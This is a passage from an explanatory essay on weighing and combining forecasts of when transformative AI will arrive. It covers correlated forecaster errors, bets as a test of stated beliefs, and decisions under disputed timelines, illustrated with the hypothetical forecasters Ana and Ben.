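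AI forecasters, like human ones, have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress. In the summer of 2026, Alexander reports, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before it did. So Ana shouldn't assume that an AI system's mistakes are unrelated to those of the human panels.

An AI system's errors could easily be related to the panel's, since these systems learn from human writing and can look up the same surveys and reports as everyone else. Suppose an AI system also forecasts 15%, is as reliable as the expert panel, and makes errors that have a correlation of 0.8 with the panel's. The two forecasts together should get a weight of 1.11, rather than the 2 they would get if their errors were unrelated, and adding the AI system's forecast lowers Ana's by less than one percentage point. Asking five similar systems would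 add little more. She would probably learn more by asking one system for the best evidence against her 75% and checking that evidence herself.

### Saying it and betting on it

When someone asks Ana for her timeline, she can say that her own reading of the evidence suggests 60%, and that she lowers this to about 26% after taking other people's opinions into account. Ben can give 15% as his own reading and 33% as his adjusted estimate.

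Two percentages may be too much for a casual conversation. When a reader asked the philosopher Toby Ord how to explain timelines to people who don't think in statistics, he suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This leaves out a lot, but it conveys the uncertainty better than a single year would.

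A bet can show which of the two figures Ana believes. Suppose a friend offers to pay her $100 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2031, in return for $30 now. At 60% she would expect to gain $30, and at 26% she would expect to lose $4. The friend, at 5%, expects to gain $25. If Ana keeps saying 60% but declines, she may be acting on the lower figure without admitting it. The friend's willingness to bet is also a little more evidence that they believe their own 5% figure.

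But she might have other reasons to decline. Her $30 would be tied up for five years, and $100 might be worth much less to her in a transformed economy. Her friend could instead give her $100 now, and she would repay $200 at the end of 2031 if transformative AI hasn't arrived. Ana would then expect to repay $80 if she thinks the chance of it arriving by then is 60%, and $148 if she thinks it is 26%. Even this arrangement works badly for bets on extinction, because a sceptic has to trust the other person to repay the money years later and wouldn't be alive to learn from being wrong.

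People also need to be able to tell who won. Alexander points out that prediction markets can pay out only on events that people can observe. "Society has changed as much as it did in the industrial revolution" is too vague for that. Ord prefers a threshold that matters, even if it is vague, to an exact but unimportant one. For example, a forecast of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs might depend mostly on the last few jobs that people insist on giving to a human.

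Ana and her friend at the hospital would learn more from a short-term bet on the point they dispute. The friend thinks that even if AI is capable enough, there is only a 10% chance that society will change in time. They could therefore bet on how many of the hospital's routine decisions AI will make without human approval two years from now. The result wouldn't settle the 2031 forecast, but they would both learn something about how quickly institutions change.

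### Acting when timelines are in dispute

Ana doesn't always need to decide between 26% and 38%. Suppose she is considering a five-year qualification. On some scale, it is worth 10 to her if work stays much as it is and 2 if AI transforms it, while her best alternative is worth 6 either way. If she thinks the probability of transformation is p, the qualification's expected value is 10 - 8p, which is more than 6 whenever p is below 50%. So she should take it at 5%, 26% or 38%, but not at 60%.

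Ben might be considering a precaution that uses 1 unit of his resources and is worth 5 units if transformative AI arrives by 2031. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability of that is above 20%, so he would skip it at his own estimate of 15% but take it at either 33% or 44%. In each case, taking other people's views into account changes the decision, but the exact weights do not.

Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates because the timing is uncertain. When he wrote, even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, spread his probability widely, with 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next one, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on later dates. Ord thinks that people who work on making AI go well are already hedging strongly against its early arrival, and that slower projects such as books, new organisations and foundational research are still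 worth doing. On Ord's own timelines, a book has about a one-in-five chance of coming out too late, which leaves 80% of its expected value.

One commenter agreed with much of this but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. They argued that work aimed at an early arrival does more good because an early arrival is riskier, and because it is easier to see what would help in the near future. They also expected this work to be more useful if AI arrives late than work designed for a late arrival would be if AI arrives early. Another commenter doubted that people were hedging well. They said researchers were studying the wider problems AI will cause without asking how anyone would solve them if AI arrived soon.

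The first commenter's argument depends on numbers that people can estimate. Suppose Ana has to prepare for either an early arrival or a late one, and each kind of work helps only in its own case. She should prepare for the early one if that work would do at least 2.8 times as much good. Ben, who gives an early arrival a 33% chance, needs a ratio of about 2, while someone who gives it 5% needs 19. If work for an early arrival also helps when the arrival is late, all three ratios are lower. A group can divide its effort between the two, and Ana and Ben can then each choose the part they are better at, even if they never agree on a date.
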